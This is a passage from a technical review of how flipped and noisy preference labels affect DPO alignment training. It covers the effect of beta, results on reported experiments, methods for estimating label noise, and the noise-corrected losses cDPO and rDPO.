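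Suppose a model learns one preference from nine similar comparisons, and each rater has a 90% chance of preferring the better response. If no labels are flipped, the chance that most of the nine favour the worse response is about 0.1%. It rises to 6% when 20% of labels are flipped and 31% when 40% are. When the majority is wrong, a smaller beta pushes the model further towards the worse response.

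A rough calculation shows how much extra data is needed to offset flipped labels. Each label counts as +1 if it favours the better response and −1 if it favours the worse one. If raters always prefer the better response but a fraction $\epsilon$ of their labels are flipped, the average label is $1-2\epsilon$. The random variation in this average is proportional to one over the square root of the number of pairs. To keep the average as large relative to that variation, a dataset with flips needs about $1/(1-2\epsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as one without. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 6 times at 30%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%.

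### How beta acts on a bad reference model and on bad labels

In logarithms, section three's formula for the odds has two parts, one from the reference model and one from the comparisons:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1|x)}{\pi^*(y_2|x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2|x)} + \frac{u^*}{\beta}.$$

Noisy SFT data damage the reference model, while reversed labels damage $u^*$. Beta scales only the term containing $u^*$, so a smaller beta gives the labels more influence. The labels are the more reliable source when they are good and the reference model is bad, but the less reliable source in the opposite case.

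In the example in section three, noisy SFT data reduced the reference odds from 4:1 to even, and lowering beta from 1 to 0.42 fully restored the final odds.

Now suppose that the reference model still favours the good response by 4 to 1, but flips have given the bad response five of the nine labels. The recorded log-odds for the good response are $\log(4/5) = -0.22$. At $\beta = 1$, the reference model's preference outweighs the labels, and the trained model still favours the good response by 3.2 to 1. At $\beta = 0.42$ the ratio falls to 2.4 to 1, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the trained model favours the bad response by 2.3 to 1.

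Section three showed that a smaller beta can't repair every kind of damage to the reference model, such as a change in the odds between responses with equal rewards. However, reversed comparisons don't always make a small beta harmful. If data were unlimited, comparisons were spread evenly over the responses, and fewer than 50% were flipped at random, a very small beta would still put nearly all the probability on the best response, because the flips wouldn't change the ranking of the responses. The case against lowering beta therefore depends mainly on data being limited, as they always are in practice.

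Wu and colleagues tested a smaller beta on IMDB with 40% of the pairs swapped. The model still performed worse than one trained on the unaltered labels. Comparing against clean training is a stricter test than the one in their experiment with noisy SFT data, which compared two values of beta on the same data. The smaller beta could have recovered some of the loss, so the experiment shows only that it doesn't repair the damage fully.

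A larger beta reduces the influence of reversed labels, but it also reduces that of correct ones and holds the model closer to the SFT model that training should improve. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, found that increasing beta generally didn't help, and that it made the results worse on Reddit summaries with random flips. Increasing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to discourage memorisation, also did significant harm.

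### How much performance DPO loses

Wu and colleagues measured the effect of flips on Pythia 2.8B by reversing labels in the HH training data. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) reports a similar test with PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model. The task was to write plans for everyday activities, such as going to see a film, using the Plasma Plan dataset. A larger model, PaLM 2-L, judged the plans against its own. The last row of the table applies the rough calculation above.

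| | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B on HH, preference accuracy (%) | 63.63 | 62.27 | 61.28 | 58.54 | 55.23 |
| PaLM 2-XS on Plasma Plan, win rate (%) | 83.16 | 83.04 | 81.53 | 79.56 | – |
| Clean pairs worth as much as 100 noisy ones | 100 | 64 | 36 | 16 | 4 |

On HH, the 8.4-point drop in accuracy removed more than 60% of DPO's advantage over guessing, which gives 50%. DPO's win rate against the dataset's chosen responses, with GPT-4 as the judge, fell from 54.36% to 49.00%.

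HH also contained wrong labels before the experiment began. Im and Li cite an estimate of 25% to 30%. If 25% of the labels were already wrong at random, reversing 40% of all labels would correct some of them and bring the total wrong to 45%. The experiment would then have covered flip rates from 25% to 45%. Errors in the test labels would also make the measured decline in accuracy smaller than the real one. If a quarter of the test labels were wrong, independently of the model's answers, the measured accuracies of 63.63% and 55.23% would correspond to real accuracies of about 77% and 60%, a decline twice as large.

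On Plasma Plan, flipping 30% of the comparisons lowered the win rate by only 3.6 points, so DPO kept most of its gain over the SFT model, which had a win rate of 47.74%. The test used 861 prompts and one training run per setting. Sampling error alone is about 1.3 points for each figure, so the difference between no added flips and 10% flips is too small to be meaningful.

Gao and colleagues found much larger losses at high flip rates. They trained T5-Large (770 million parameters) on Reddit summaries and on the helpfulness part of HH. For each prompt, the SFT model generated eight responses, which they grouped into four pairs. They took the correct labels from a separate 11-billion-parameter reward model, then added errors. They used the same reward model to measure how often the trained model's responses beat the SFT model's.

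Below a flip rate of 30%, each 10-point increase reduced the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could reduce it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still beat the SFT model more than half the time at a flip rate of 45%. At 50%, where the labels carry no information, its win rate fell below half, so training on them made the model worse.

More recently, Ji and Wan (2026), in *TLRS-DPO*, reversed 20% of the labels and report a drop of 2.9%. This is hard to compare with the earlier results because their method is a modified one that penalises particular tokens in the rejected response. Their main models, Llama-3-Instruct 8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, are also well behind the leading models of 2026. A stronger model may benefit from separating good and bad responses more clearly, but it may also memorise wrong labels more easily.

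### Why the reported losses differ

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the different ranges of flip rates tested. The Plasma Plan test stopped at 30%, and below that rate Gao and colleagues also found fairly modest losses. Their largest losses came between 40% and 50%. The rough calculation also predicts that the damage accelerates as the flip rate rises. Raising the rate from zero to 10% has about the same effect as losing a third of the data, while raising it from 30% to 40% has the same effect as losing three-quarters of what remains, and at 50% the effective amount of data is zero.

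The experiments also differed in how easy it was to tell the two responses in a pair apart. Each Plasma Plan pair contained one plan by a person and one by PaLM 2-L. After DPO, the model ranked 94.0% of new pairs of this kind correctly, compared with 63.6% for Pythia 2.8B on HH. If the preferred plans share obvious features, thousands of correct labels train the model to favour those features and can outweigh many reversed ones. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the same SFT model wrote both responses, so the differences between them were probably less consistent.

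The measures aren't equivalent either. Preference accuracy depends only on whether each margin is positive or negative, so halving every margin would leave it unchanged but could still alter what the model writes. A win rate measures the writing, but its sensitivity depends on the opponent. A model that has learned nothing should win about half the time against its own SFT model. Against a much stronger opponent, a model might lose nearly every comparison whether or not its training data contained flips.

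Finally, the Plasma Plan figures may benefit from how the researchers selected their models. They saved copies throughout training, used an AI judge to compare four late ones, and kept the best. This could have excluded copies that had memorised too many wrong labels. Separating these causes would require applying the same flip rates to several datasets with the same model, judge and selection method.

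### Guarantees for training on noisy labels

Im and Li prove that, under certain conditions, a model can rank nearly all new pairs correctly despite a high flip rate. Their model of the data has two possible answers, each right for half the prompts. A language model represents each prompt as a list of $d$ numbers, and these lists form two clusters, one for each correct answer. A parameter $\gamma$ measures how tight the clusters are.

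With $N$ training pairs, their result applies if the flip rate satisfies

$$\epsilon \le \frac{1}{2} - C\,\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}.$$

The share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly is then, with high probability, at most

$$c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right),$$

where $C$ and $c$ are constants. The flip rate appears in the condition but not in the limit on errors. More data therefore allow the model to tolerate more flips, and tighter clusters make errors rarer. If $C$ were 1 and $\gamma$ were 1, the condition would allow a flip rate of about 25% with 1,000 pairs and 47% with 100,000.

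The proof also assumes that the clusters are far enough apart, that flips are random, and that training stops while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. Early stopping is realistic for fine-tuning, but it means the proof doesn't cover the later stage, when memorisation does most harm. The two fixed answers are a bigger simplification, because real responses are long and differ from prompt to prompt. The theorem concerns ranking and doesn't establish how well the model writes.

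When the clusters are looser or closer together, the number of pairs needed grows at least in proportion to $1/\big(\gamma^2(1-2\epsilon)^2\big)$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The dependence on the flip rate matches the rough calculation above. Chowdhury and colleagues find the same dependence for their corrected version of DPO, showing that its error in a simplified model with $d$ parameters and $n$ pairs is at most on the order of $\frac{1}{1-2\epsilon}\sqrt{d/n}$. Their guarantee assumes a known flip rate and doesn't cover ordinary DPO.

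Im and Li tested their predictions with Llama-3.1-8B on sets of statements that reveal particular attitudes. One set concerned a desire to remove safety precautions, and another a willingness to make acausal trades, which are bargains between parties that can't communicate but can predict each other's choices. The distance between the two cluster centres was 5.1 for the first set and 18.3 for the second. As the flip rate rose, accuracy on the first set soon began to fall steadily, while accuracy on the second held up until higher rates.

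An instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B separated the clusters further and was more robust on both sets, while the smaller Llama-3.2-3B separated them less and was less robust. This supports the prediction that separation protects against flips, although two sets of statements are a small sample.

The theorem's conditions may not hold for these data. The lists, treated as vectors, had an average length of about 140. If the distances between the centres are on the same scale, the two directions are only about 8 degrees apart in the well-separated set and 2 degrees apart in the other. The theorem requires a sufficiently large angle, so its guarantee may not cover these experiments, though they may still support its general pattern.

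### Flips that depend on the example

Random flips preserve the order because they affect every comparison alike. Real errors may be more common for some kinds of response. Let $\epsilon_1$ be the chance of an error when the rater prefers $y_1$, and $\epsilon_2$ the chance when the rater prefers $y_2$. The recorded preference is then

$$\tilde{p} = (1-\epsilon_1)\,p + \epsilon_2\,(1-p).$$

Suppose that 70% of raters would prefer a short answer to a long one after careful reading, but 40% of those raters judge hastily and pick the long answer. Nobody makes the opposite mistake. Raters then choose the short answer only $0.6 \times 0.7 = 42\%$ of the time, so DPO learns to rank the long answer higher even though only 28% of the labels are wrong.

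An average flip rate can hide this problem. Suppose one pair in ten sets a fluent falsehood against a clumsy truth, and raters choose the falsehood in 80% of those pairs but make mistakes on only 2% of the others. The overall error rate is 9.8%. If errors at that rate were random, the best margin when one response is certainly preferred would be 2.22 in favour of that response. For the pairs with falsehoods, the best margin is $\log(0.2/0.8) = -1.39$.

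More data of the same kind would make the model more certain of this wrong preference, and a smaller beta would strengthen it. A margin of −1.39 multiplies the odds in favour of the falsehood by 16 at $\beta = 0.5$ and by about a million at $\beta = 0.1$.

Gao and colleagues compared random flips with two kinds of error that depend on the example, and found no significant difference in harm when the overall error rate was the same. The first kind was the uncertain labelling described in section two, which mostly affects close pairs. For the second, they added a random error to each response's reward before choosing the winner. In each comparison, the better response had more than a 50% chance of winning, so neither kind of error could consistently favour the worse one. Their conclusion that the rate of noise matters more than its type therefore doesn't extend to consistent biases, such as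 a preference for length or fluency.

The type of noise did affect whether filtering the data helped. Gao and colleagues removed pairs whose responses had similar rewards, which lowered the error rate for the two example-dependent kinds of noise and improved the trained model. Removing more than half the pairs still gave better results than keeping them all. The same filter didn't help with random flips, because they were just as common among the remaining pairs. The filter used the reward model that had supplied the correct labels, which developers wouldn't have with real data.

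Im and Li suggest that their theorem also covers flip rates that vary between examples, if one uses the average rate, because the proof limits the total number of reversed labels. This is plausible when the errors are unrelated to the content of the responses. In the example with falsehoods, however, the errors are concentrated on one kind of comparison, so the model learns the wrong preference for a tenth of the pairs even though the average flip rate is below 10%.

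## Measuring the two kinds of noise in real data

When researchers deliberately flip 20% of the labels in a dataset, they know the flip rate and which pairs they changed, but they have no such record of the errors that were already there. Estimating the rate of those existing errors requires independent evidence of which labels are correct, and the available methods differ mainly in where they get that evidence.

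### Why one label is not enough

A single label in favour of summary B of the marriage-proposal post could be a slip or a sincere minority preference (section one). More labels for the same pair would show how often people pick summary A, but not why some pick B. If 74% of the labels favour A, the share of people who prefer A could be 90% with a flip rate of 20%, 100% with a flip rate of 26%, or 74% with no errors.

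*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) expresses the recorded preference for a pair as a function of the true preference and an error rate in each direction. A dataset with one label per pair therefore has a single yes-or-no observation for three unknowns. Estimating them requires an assumption, for example that most pairs are clear-cut, that errors are equally common everywhere, or that some other judge is right.

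### What agreement between raters implies

The most direct check is to label the same pairs again. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this for the Reddit summaries in *Robust Preference Optimization with Provable Noise Tolerance for LLMs*, using human annotators for 200 pairs and two language models, Llama-2-70B and Qwen-Max, for 1,000. Agreement among the annotators, the models and the dataset's own labels ranged from 57% to 76%, which Liang and colleagues interpreted as roughly 25% to 45% noise.

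That reading is close to the rate of disagreement, which is 24% to 43%. Disagreement equals the error rate only if one of the two parties is always right. If both make errors independently at the same rate $e$, and every pair has a clear right answer, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$a = (1-e)^2 + e^2 = 1 - 2e(1-e), \qquad\text{so}\qquad e = \frac{1 - \sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

The table applies this formula to Liang and colleagues' range and to two figures cited in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024).

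| Comparison | Agreement | Error rate if one party is always right | Error rate if both err equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, lowest | 57% | 43% | 31% |
| Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers | 63% | 37% | 25% |
| OpenAI's labellers with one another | 72.6% | 27% | 16% |
| Reddit summaries, highest | 76% | 24% | 14% |

On these assumptions, the Reddit figures imply error rates of about 14% to 31%, but sampling error widens this range. The 57% figure may come from one of the comparisons with human annotators, which covered only 200 pairs. If so, its margin of error is about 7 points, which makes it compatible with error rates from 24% to 50%.

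When some pairs are close calls, the true error rate is lower than the formula's estimate. Suppose 40% of the pairs are toss-ups, on which two raters agree half the time, and each rater makes errors on 5% of the rest. They will agree on 74% of all pairs. From this, the formula gives an error rate of 15%, three times the real rate on the pairs that aren't toss-ups. As section one showed, raters can also disagree without making any errors. If each prefers the better response with probability 0.69, they will agree 57% of the time.

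Shared biases have the opposite effect. Suppose a bias toward long answers leads both raters to the same wrong choice on 20% of pairs, and each makes independent errors on 5% of the remaining pairs. They agree 92% of the time, so the formula gives an error rate of 4%, but 24% of each rater's labels are wrong. High agreement between two language models is therefore weak evidence that their labels are accurate, since models trained on similar text may well have similar biases.

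A third rater makes it possible to drop the assumption of equal error rates. For raters $i$ and $j$ with error rates $e_i$ and $e_j$,

$$2a_{ij} - 1 = (1-2e_i)(1-2e_j).$$

Three raters give three such equations for three unknown error rates. If raters 1 and 2 agree on 76% of pairs, 1 and 3 on 70%, and 2 and 3 on 65%, their error rates are about 8%, 19% and 26%. But the equations still require clear-cut pairs and independent errors, and adding raters of the same kind doesn't remove a bias they all share.

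### Where the 20–40% estimate comes from

Gao and colleagues, whose experiments with flipped labels section five described, state that 20% to 40% of the preference pairs used in training are noisy. They collected the figure from six earlier papers. It covers three kinds of judge:

| Judge | Reported noise rates |
|---|---|
| People | 19–37% |
| AI judges | 15% to about 41% |
| Reward models | 21–37% |

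The range for people, 19% to 37%, comes from a single paper, Zheng and colleagues' *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). Both figures appear to be rates at which people disagreed with one another, 19% when tied votes were excluded and 37% when they were included. If so, much of the gap comes from how ties were treated rather than from mistakes.

The other rates are for AI judges and reward models, and presumably measure how often these contradict human labels. When a model contradicts a label, either may be wrong. If each is wrong 15% of the time, independently, they will disagree on about 26% of pairs. The 20–40% range is therefore best read as a range of disagreement rates. The share of wrong labels in a typical dataset could be well below it, or above it if the judges have a bias in common.

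Some descriptions of the problem don't make this distinction. A summary of *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* gives the figure as "up to 40% errors due to human mistakes or biases", which matches the top of the range but treats all of it as error.

### Checking labels with other models

Reward models can help identify which individual pairs may be noisy, while an agreement rate only describes the dataset as a whole. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same HH comparisons, each in a different order. For every pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score and averaged the difference across the ten models to get the preference strength. It was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, meaning that the rejected response scored higher on average even though the models had been trained on the opposite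 label.

In one of these pairs, with a strength of −5.86, the responses answer a question about how to study efficiently for a test. The chosen response is "That's a tough one", and the rejected one gives several strategies. In another pair, with a strength very close to zero, both responses ask the user what kind of running they mean.

Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4 label the validation pairs. It agreed with 16.4% of the original labels among the 500 pairs with the lowest strength, 54.4% among those near zero and 95.6% among the 500 with the highest. The ranking is therefore informative, but the 25% isn't an error rate. Many pairs just below zero are probably close calls, and the reward models may have learned to reproduce some wrong labels, which would leave those errors undetected. The ten models also learned from the same data, so they are likely to share its biases, which averaging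 doesn't remove.

Training a separate reward model on each tenth of the data gave similar results. Models trained on the two tenths with the lowest strength did worse than chance on the validation set, and models trained on the next two were near chance. Reversing the labels in the lowest two tenths made them useful for training. Wrong labels would explain this, but so would sincere minority preferences, which also disagree with most of the validation labels.

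The benefit of correction also depended on the test. The uncorrected reward model did better than the corrected ones on the original validation labels, but on GPT-4's labels its accuracy fluctuated while the corrected models' accuracy was stable. Wang and colleagues conclude that the uncorrected model had overfitted to noise, which is plausible if GPT-4's labels are better than the originals. In full RLHF training, with GPT-4-turbo as the judge, correction clearly improved answers to harmful prompts but helped less with ordinary requests.

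Overall accuracy is a less useful sign of noise than these differences between scores. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes reward models trained on HH data after random swaps of up to 50% of the labels. Accuracy and the average margin between chosen and rejected responses did not fall together, because accuracy ignores the size of the margin (section five). The margin halved at a swap rate of 16% for a model with 86 million parameters and 33% for one with 2 billion. Because these rates differ twofold, estimating noise from the margin requires calibrating it on each model first.

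### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, averaged over its $T$ tokens:

$$\text{PPL}(y|x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\log \pi(y|x)\right).$$

A 20-token summary with a log-probability of −40 has a perplexity of about 7.4. A 10-token summary with a log-probability of −25 has a perplexity of about 12.2, so it is more surprising per token although its total probability is higher.

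*Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences* proposes PerpCorrect, which compares the perplexities of the two responses in each pair. If the chosen response has much higher perplexity than the rejected one, PerpCorrect reverses the label. This works only if the model already assigns lower perplexity to good responses than to bad ones. In tests with artificially flipped labels, DPO on the corrected data did better than ordinary DPO at every flip rate. Natural errors may be harder to find than random flips if they fall mostly on pairs whose responses are close in quality.

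Perplexity is also biased towards familiar styles. *Rectify Evaluation Preference* (2025) found that language models checking solutions to mathematical problems were more likely to judge a solution wrong the further it departed from their own style, as measured by perplexity. In a preference dataset, a correct label could look reversed because the correct answer is written in an unusual style.

### The DPO margin

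DPO produces its own evidence during training, because a strongly negative margin means that the model's ranking contradicts the label. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, use it to sort pairs into clean, flipped and tied. They first standardise the margin,

$$z = \frac{u - \mu}{s},$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are running estimates of the average margin and its standard deviation. A high $z$ counts as evidence for a clean label, a low $z$ for a flipped one, and a value near zero for a tie. The method turns this evidence into three weights that sum to one.

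Each weight depends on how a pair's margin compares with the average, so adding the weights up doesn't give a noise rate. Suppose the average margin is 3 and the standard deviation is 2. A pair with a margin of 1 has $z = -1$, even though the model agrees with its label. If the method starts with equal weights and its two sensitivity settings are 1, this pair gets a weight of 79% for "flipped". If the margins are normally distributed, 16% of pairs lie at least that far below the average, even if every label is right. Cho and colleagues caution that the weights are not calibrated probabilities.

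A model can also memorise a wrong label, and its margin then agrees with that label. Cho and colleagues first train with ordinary DPO for a period because the margins are uninformative at the start. The margins are therefore useful after the model has learned general patterns but before it memorises individual pairs. It is safer to calculate the margin with a model that never trained on the pair.

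The "tied" category includes pairs in which both responses are good and pairs in which both are bad. Grouping them together is reasonable for deciding which direction to train in, but it means the margin can't detect pointwise noise.

### Difficult pairs and wrong pairs

A pair can contradict a model's ranking because the label is wrong or because the model isn't capable enough to rank the pair correctly. For example, a small model may rank a proof with a subtle mistake above a correct one. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* that many pairs that look mislabelled are correctly labelled but too hard for the model.

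One study measured the difficulty of preference pairs by training a model with DPO on one half of a dataset and calculating the loss on each pair in the other half, repeating this with three random splits. The results closely matched a slower measure, the training step after which a model consistently ranks a held-out pair correctly. Models from 2 to 9 billion parameters learned 300 test pairs in much the same order, whatever sample of the data they trained on. This shows that difficulty is a stable property of a pair, but a mislabelled pair would also be consistently hard to learn.

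To test for wrong labels, they reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in Argilla-dpo-mix-7k, a small, high-quality dataset. The hard pairs still lowered performance. This result rules out only that a clear majority of those labels were wrong, because if a quarter had been wrong, reversing all of them would have left three-quarters wrong.

Leaving out the hardest 40% did improve the results, however. By section five's rough calculation, a group in which a share $w$ of labels is wrong contributes $1-2w$ on average. Reversing the group therefore helps only if $w$ is above one half, and deleting it helps mainly if $w$ is close to or above one half. Wrong labels alone would explain both this improvement and the earlier result only if about half the labels in the group were wrong. A more natural explanation is that these pairs are too close or too difficult to teach the model anything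 useful in either order.

The same reasoning explains why reversal worked for Wang and colleagues. They applied it to a group of HH pairs that probably contained far more errors. GPT-4's labels differed from about 84% of the labels at the bottom of their ranking.

Gao, Li and colleagues compared relabelling with deletion on UltraFeedback, which is known to contain mislabelled pairs. They used a reward model called ArmoRM to identify which labels to reverse. For deletion, they dropped the hardest half of the data and trained on the rest in order of difficulty. The table gives length-controlled win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2.

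| Training data | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, original labels | 15.1 | 18.2 |
| All pairs, suspect labels reversed | 15.4 | 19.1 |
| Easiest half only | 27.1 | 24.9 |

Deletion gained far more than relabelling, but the comparison somewhat favours deletion. Its 50% cut-off was chosen after seeing results on the same 805 AlpacaEval instructions, scored by a different judge. The models trained after deletion also tended to write longer answers, and the length correction may not fully remove that advantage. Relabelling was also limited by the accuracy of ArmoRM's judgements.

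Model size provides a further test, because a difficult pair might become useful to a larger model, whereas a wrong label should not. With Qwen 2.5 models on the Argilla data, the best share of pairs to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. This supports the argument about difficulty, although larger models may also tolerate wrong labels better.

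Other studies combine relabelling and deletion. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained a small model on 30% of the human labels in HH and used it to label the remaining pairs. A larger model trained on the small model's labels generally did better than one trained on the human labels for the same pairs. Keeping only the 30% of pairs on which the small model was most confident improved the results further.

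A small model can do this without understanding preferences better than people do, because it learns the patterns most labels share and doesn't reproduce every mistake. But the pairs it is confident about are also likely to be the easy ones, so the improvement doesn't show how many human labels were wrong. Each result came from a single training run and was scored by a reward model. Each run made five passes through the data, which gives a model plenty of time to memorise human errors.

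*Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) compares scores for individual responses with human choices. The scores and choices agreed on about 68% of 5,200 pairs. Where they disagreed, labels based on the scores led to better training results by the chosen measure. As in the other experiments, human judges would have to confirm that the original labels were mistakes, because an automatic measure may reward the same features as the scores.

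### Rating responses one at a time

Rating a single response requires a standard of quality, and such ratings are less consistent than comparisons (section two). One rater may give a response 3 out of 5 while another gives it 4, and a general impression of quality can lead a rater to miss a factual error.

Reward models score responses quickly and cheaply, but most are trained on comparisons between responses to the same prompt, which determine only the differences between those responses' scores. If an answer about tax law scores 2 and an answer about holidays scores 4, the gap may reflect the prompts more than the answers. Comparing a response with others to the same prompt, as filtered DPO does, is safer, but it can't identify a prompt for which every response is poor.

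A scorer's bias toward length can distort estimates of both kinds of noise. Suppose a scorer adds 0.01 per token, regardless of content. A response that is 100 tokens longer gains 1 point, enough to cancel a true reward gap of 1. Short, accurate answers then look low-quality, and correct labels that favour them look reversed. Both errors would come from the same fault in the scorer, but an analyst could easily mistake them for separate findings about the data.

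Perplexity detects scrambled words well but fluent falsehoods poorly. It can also miss obvious failures, such as a summary that consists of the word "when" forty times. The text becomes highly predictable after the first few repetitions, so its perplexity may be very low.

A human audit avoids some of these problems because auditors check a random sample of responses against a written standard and have time to look up facts. If 10% of 400 sampled responses are unacceptable, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. Auditors still disagree with each other, and the earlier calculation about agreement applies to them too.

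### Measuring both kinds in one dataset

None of these studies reports separate rates of pointwise and pairwise noise for the same dataset, though some come close. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) covers both kinds of noise in its definition of a noise-free pair for prompts with several explicit requirements. The chosen response must meet every requirement and be strictly better than the rejected one.

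In one example, the chosen response meets requirements A, B, C and D, while the rejected one meets D, E and F. The chosen response meets more requirements, four to three, so the ranking is right, but training on the pair also teaches the model that E and F are undesirable. The paper changes the prompt to ask for the opposite of E and F. The chosen response then meets all six requirements and the rejected one only D. This works only for requirements that one can check and reverse, which excludes most of what makes an answer good.

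Qu and colleagues calculate the difference and the sum of the implicit rewards for each pair. The difference is the margin, and they suggest that the sum can reflect the overall quality of the two responses. As a measure of pointwise noise, however, the sum can mislead when comparing prompts, because it measures quality relative to what the reference model would usually write. By section one's formula, the best model's implicit reward for a response is the true reward minus $\beta \log Z(x)$. The $\beta \log Z(x)$ term cancels in the difference but appears twice in the sum. It is larger for prompts that the reference model already answers well, so a good response to an easy prompt can have a low implicit reward.

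An example from *RE-PO* (2025) shows why the two kinds of noise should be measured separately. The prompt asks for a category number and nothing else. The chosen response starts with the correct number, 13, but continues with a long series of unrelated problems and wrong answers. The rejected response gives 13 and a short explanation. RE-PO, a method that estimates how reliable each label is, gives this label a confidence of only 0.037. Swapping the two responses would correct the order, but the new chosen response would still break the instruction by adding an explanation. A count of reversed labels would miss this second error.

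A study of both kinds could start with a random sample of 1,000 pairs. One group of raters would judge single responses against a written standard, in random order and without seeing the labels. A second group would compare the two responses in each pair, also without seeing the labels, and could declare a tie. Several people would judge each item, and some would judge the same item again weeks later, to separate slips from stable preferences. For factual questions, experts would look up the answers. Comparing pairs whose responses are similar in length with the rest would show how far length influenced the judgements.

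The researchers would also need to plant some test items, including verified pairs with the labels reversed and good responses with errors added. These would show how often the raters detect a real fault, $d$, and how often they report one that isn't there, $f$. If the raters flag a share $s$ of the real data, the estimated rate of faults is

$$\frac{s - f}{d - f}.$$

If 22% are flagged, the detection rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 10%, the estimated fault rate is 17%. The planted faults would have to be about as subtle as natural ones. If they were easier to spot, the measured detection rate would be too high and the estimate too low.

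For a dataset as small as Argilla's 7,000 pairs, a team could audit every pair and train four models with DPO: one on the original data, one with only the labels corrected, one with only the poor responses rewritten, and one with both repairs. Raters would have to compare each rewritten pair again, since rewriting a response can change which one is better. Human judges would then compare the four models' answers to new prompts, which would show how much harm each kind of noise had done and whether repairing one made the other matter less.

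## Losses that assume a known rate of reversed labels

Auditing every pair is too expensive for most datasets. A cheaper approach is to leave the wrong labels in place and change the loss to allow for them. The simplest version requires only the flip rate $\epsilon$, not a list of the reversed pairs.

### Two ways to use the flip rate

Let $\ell(u) = -\log\sigma(u)$ be the DPO loss for a pair with margin $u$. Swapping the labels changes the margin to $-u$ and the loss to $\ell(-u)$.

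Eric Mitchell, a co-author of the original DPO paper, proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) in 2023. It takes a weighted average of the two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\epsilon)\,\ell(u) + \epsilon\,\ell(-u).$$

This is a form of label smoothing, a common technique for training classifiers. At a flip rate of 20%, it treats every label as 80% certain.

Robust DPO (rDPO), which Chowdhury and colleagues proposed, subtracts the swapped loss instead of adding it, then rescales the result:

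$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\ell(u) - \epsilon\,\ell(-u)}{1-2\epsilon}.$$

The subtraction cancels what reversed labels contribute on average. To see this, suppose the correct label gives a margin of $u$. The dataset records that label with probability $1-\epsilon$ and the reversed one, with margin $-u$, with probability $\epsilon$. The average rDPO loss is then

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)\big[(1-\epsilon)\ell(u) - \epsilon\,\ell(-u)\big] + \epsilon\big[(1-\epsilon)\ell(-u) - \epsilon\,\ell(u)\big]}{1-2\epsilon} = \frac{(1-\epsilon)^2 - \epsilon^2}{1-2\epsilon}\,\ell(u) = \ell(u).$$

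The $\ell(-u)$ terms cancel, and $(1-\epsilon)^2 - \epsilon^2$ equals $1-2\epsilon$. The average is the DPO loss on the correct label, so rDPO is an unbiased estimate of it. For cDPO, the same average is

$$\big[(1-\epsilon)^2 + \epsilon^2\big]\,\ell(u) + 2\epsilon(1-\epsilon)\,\ell(-u).$$

At a flip rate of 20%, cDPO puts an average weight of 0.68 on the correct label and 0.32 on the wrong one. Ordinary DPO, which makes no correction, has average weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on the same data, so it is closer to the clean loss than cDPO is.

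In section five, no single beta could restore preferences of 60%, 90% and 99% after 20% of the labels had flipped. With enough data, rDPO restores all three. Its average loss is lowest when

$$\sigma(u) = \frac{\tilde{p} - \epsilon}{1-2\epsilon},$$

where $\tilde{p}$ is the recorded preference. This converts the recorded 56%, 74% and 79.4% back to the original values.

### How hard each loss pulls

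Because $\ell(-u) = \ell(u) + u$, both corrections add a multiple of the margin to the DPO loss. The multiple is $\epsilon$ for cDPO and $-\epsilon/(1-2\epsilon)$ for rDPO. A pair's weight in the gradient is therefore $\sigma(-u) - \epsilon$ with cDPO and $\sigma(-u) + \epsilon/(1-2\epsilon)$ with rDPO. At a flip rate of 20%, the weights are as follows.

| Margin for the recorded label | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
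|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0 | −0.20 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.45 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.21 |

A negative weight pushes the margin back down. With cDPO, the weight reaches zero at a margin of $\log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}$, or 1.39 here, which limits how confidently the model can memorise any label, including correct ones. For a group of similar pairs on which all raters agree, the average cDPO loss is lowest at a margin of 0.75, compared with 1.39 for ordinary DPO on the same noisy labels.

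With 20% of labels reversed, the weight under rDPO never falls below 0.33. The correction adds the same amount to every pair's weight, whether or not its label looks suspect. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that rDPO takes larger steps than DPO in the wrong direction on reversed pairs, but correct pairs outnumber them. If the better response has a margin of 2, correct labels contribute $0.8 \times 0.45 = 0.36$ in its favour and reversed labels contribute $0.2 \times 1.21 = 0.24$ against it. The difference is 0.12, the same as the weight of a clean label under DPO.

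### Why an unbiased loss can still overfit

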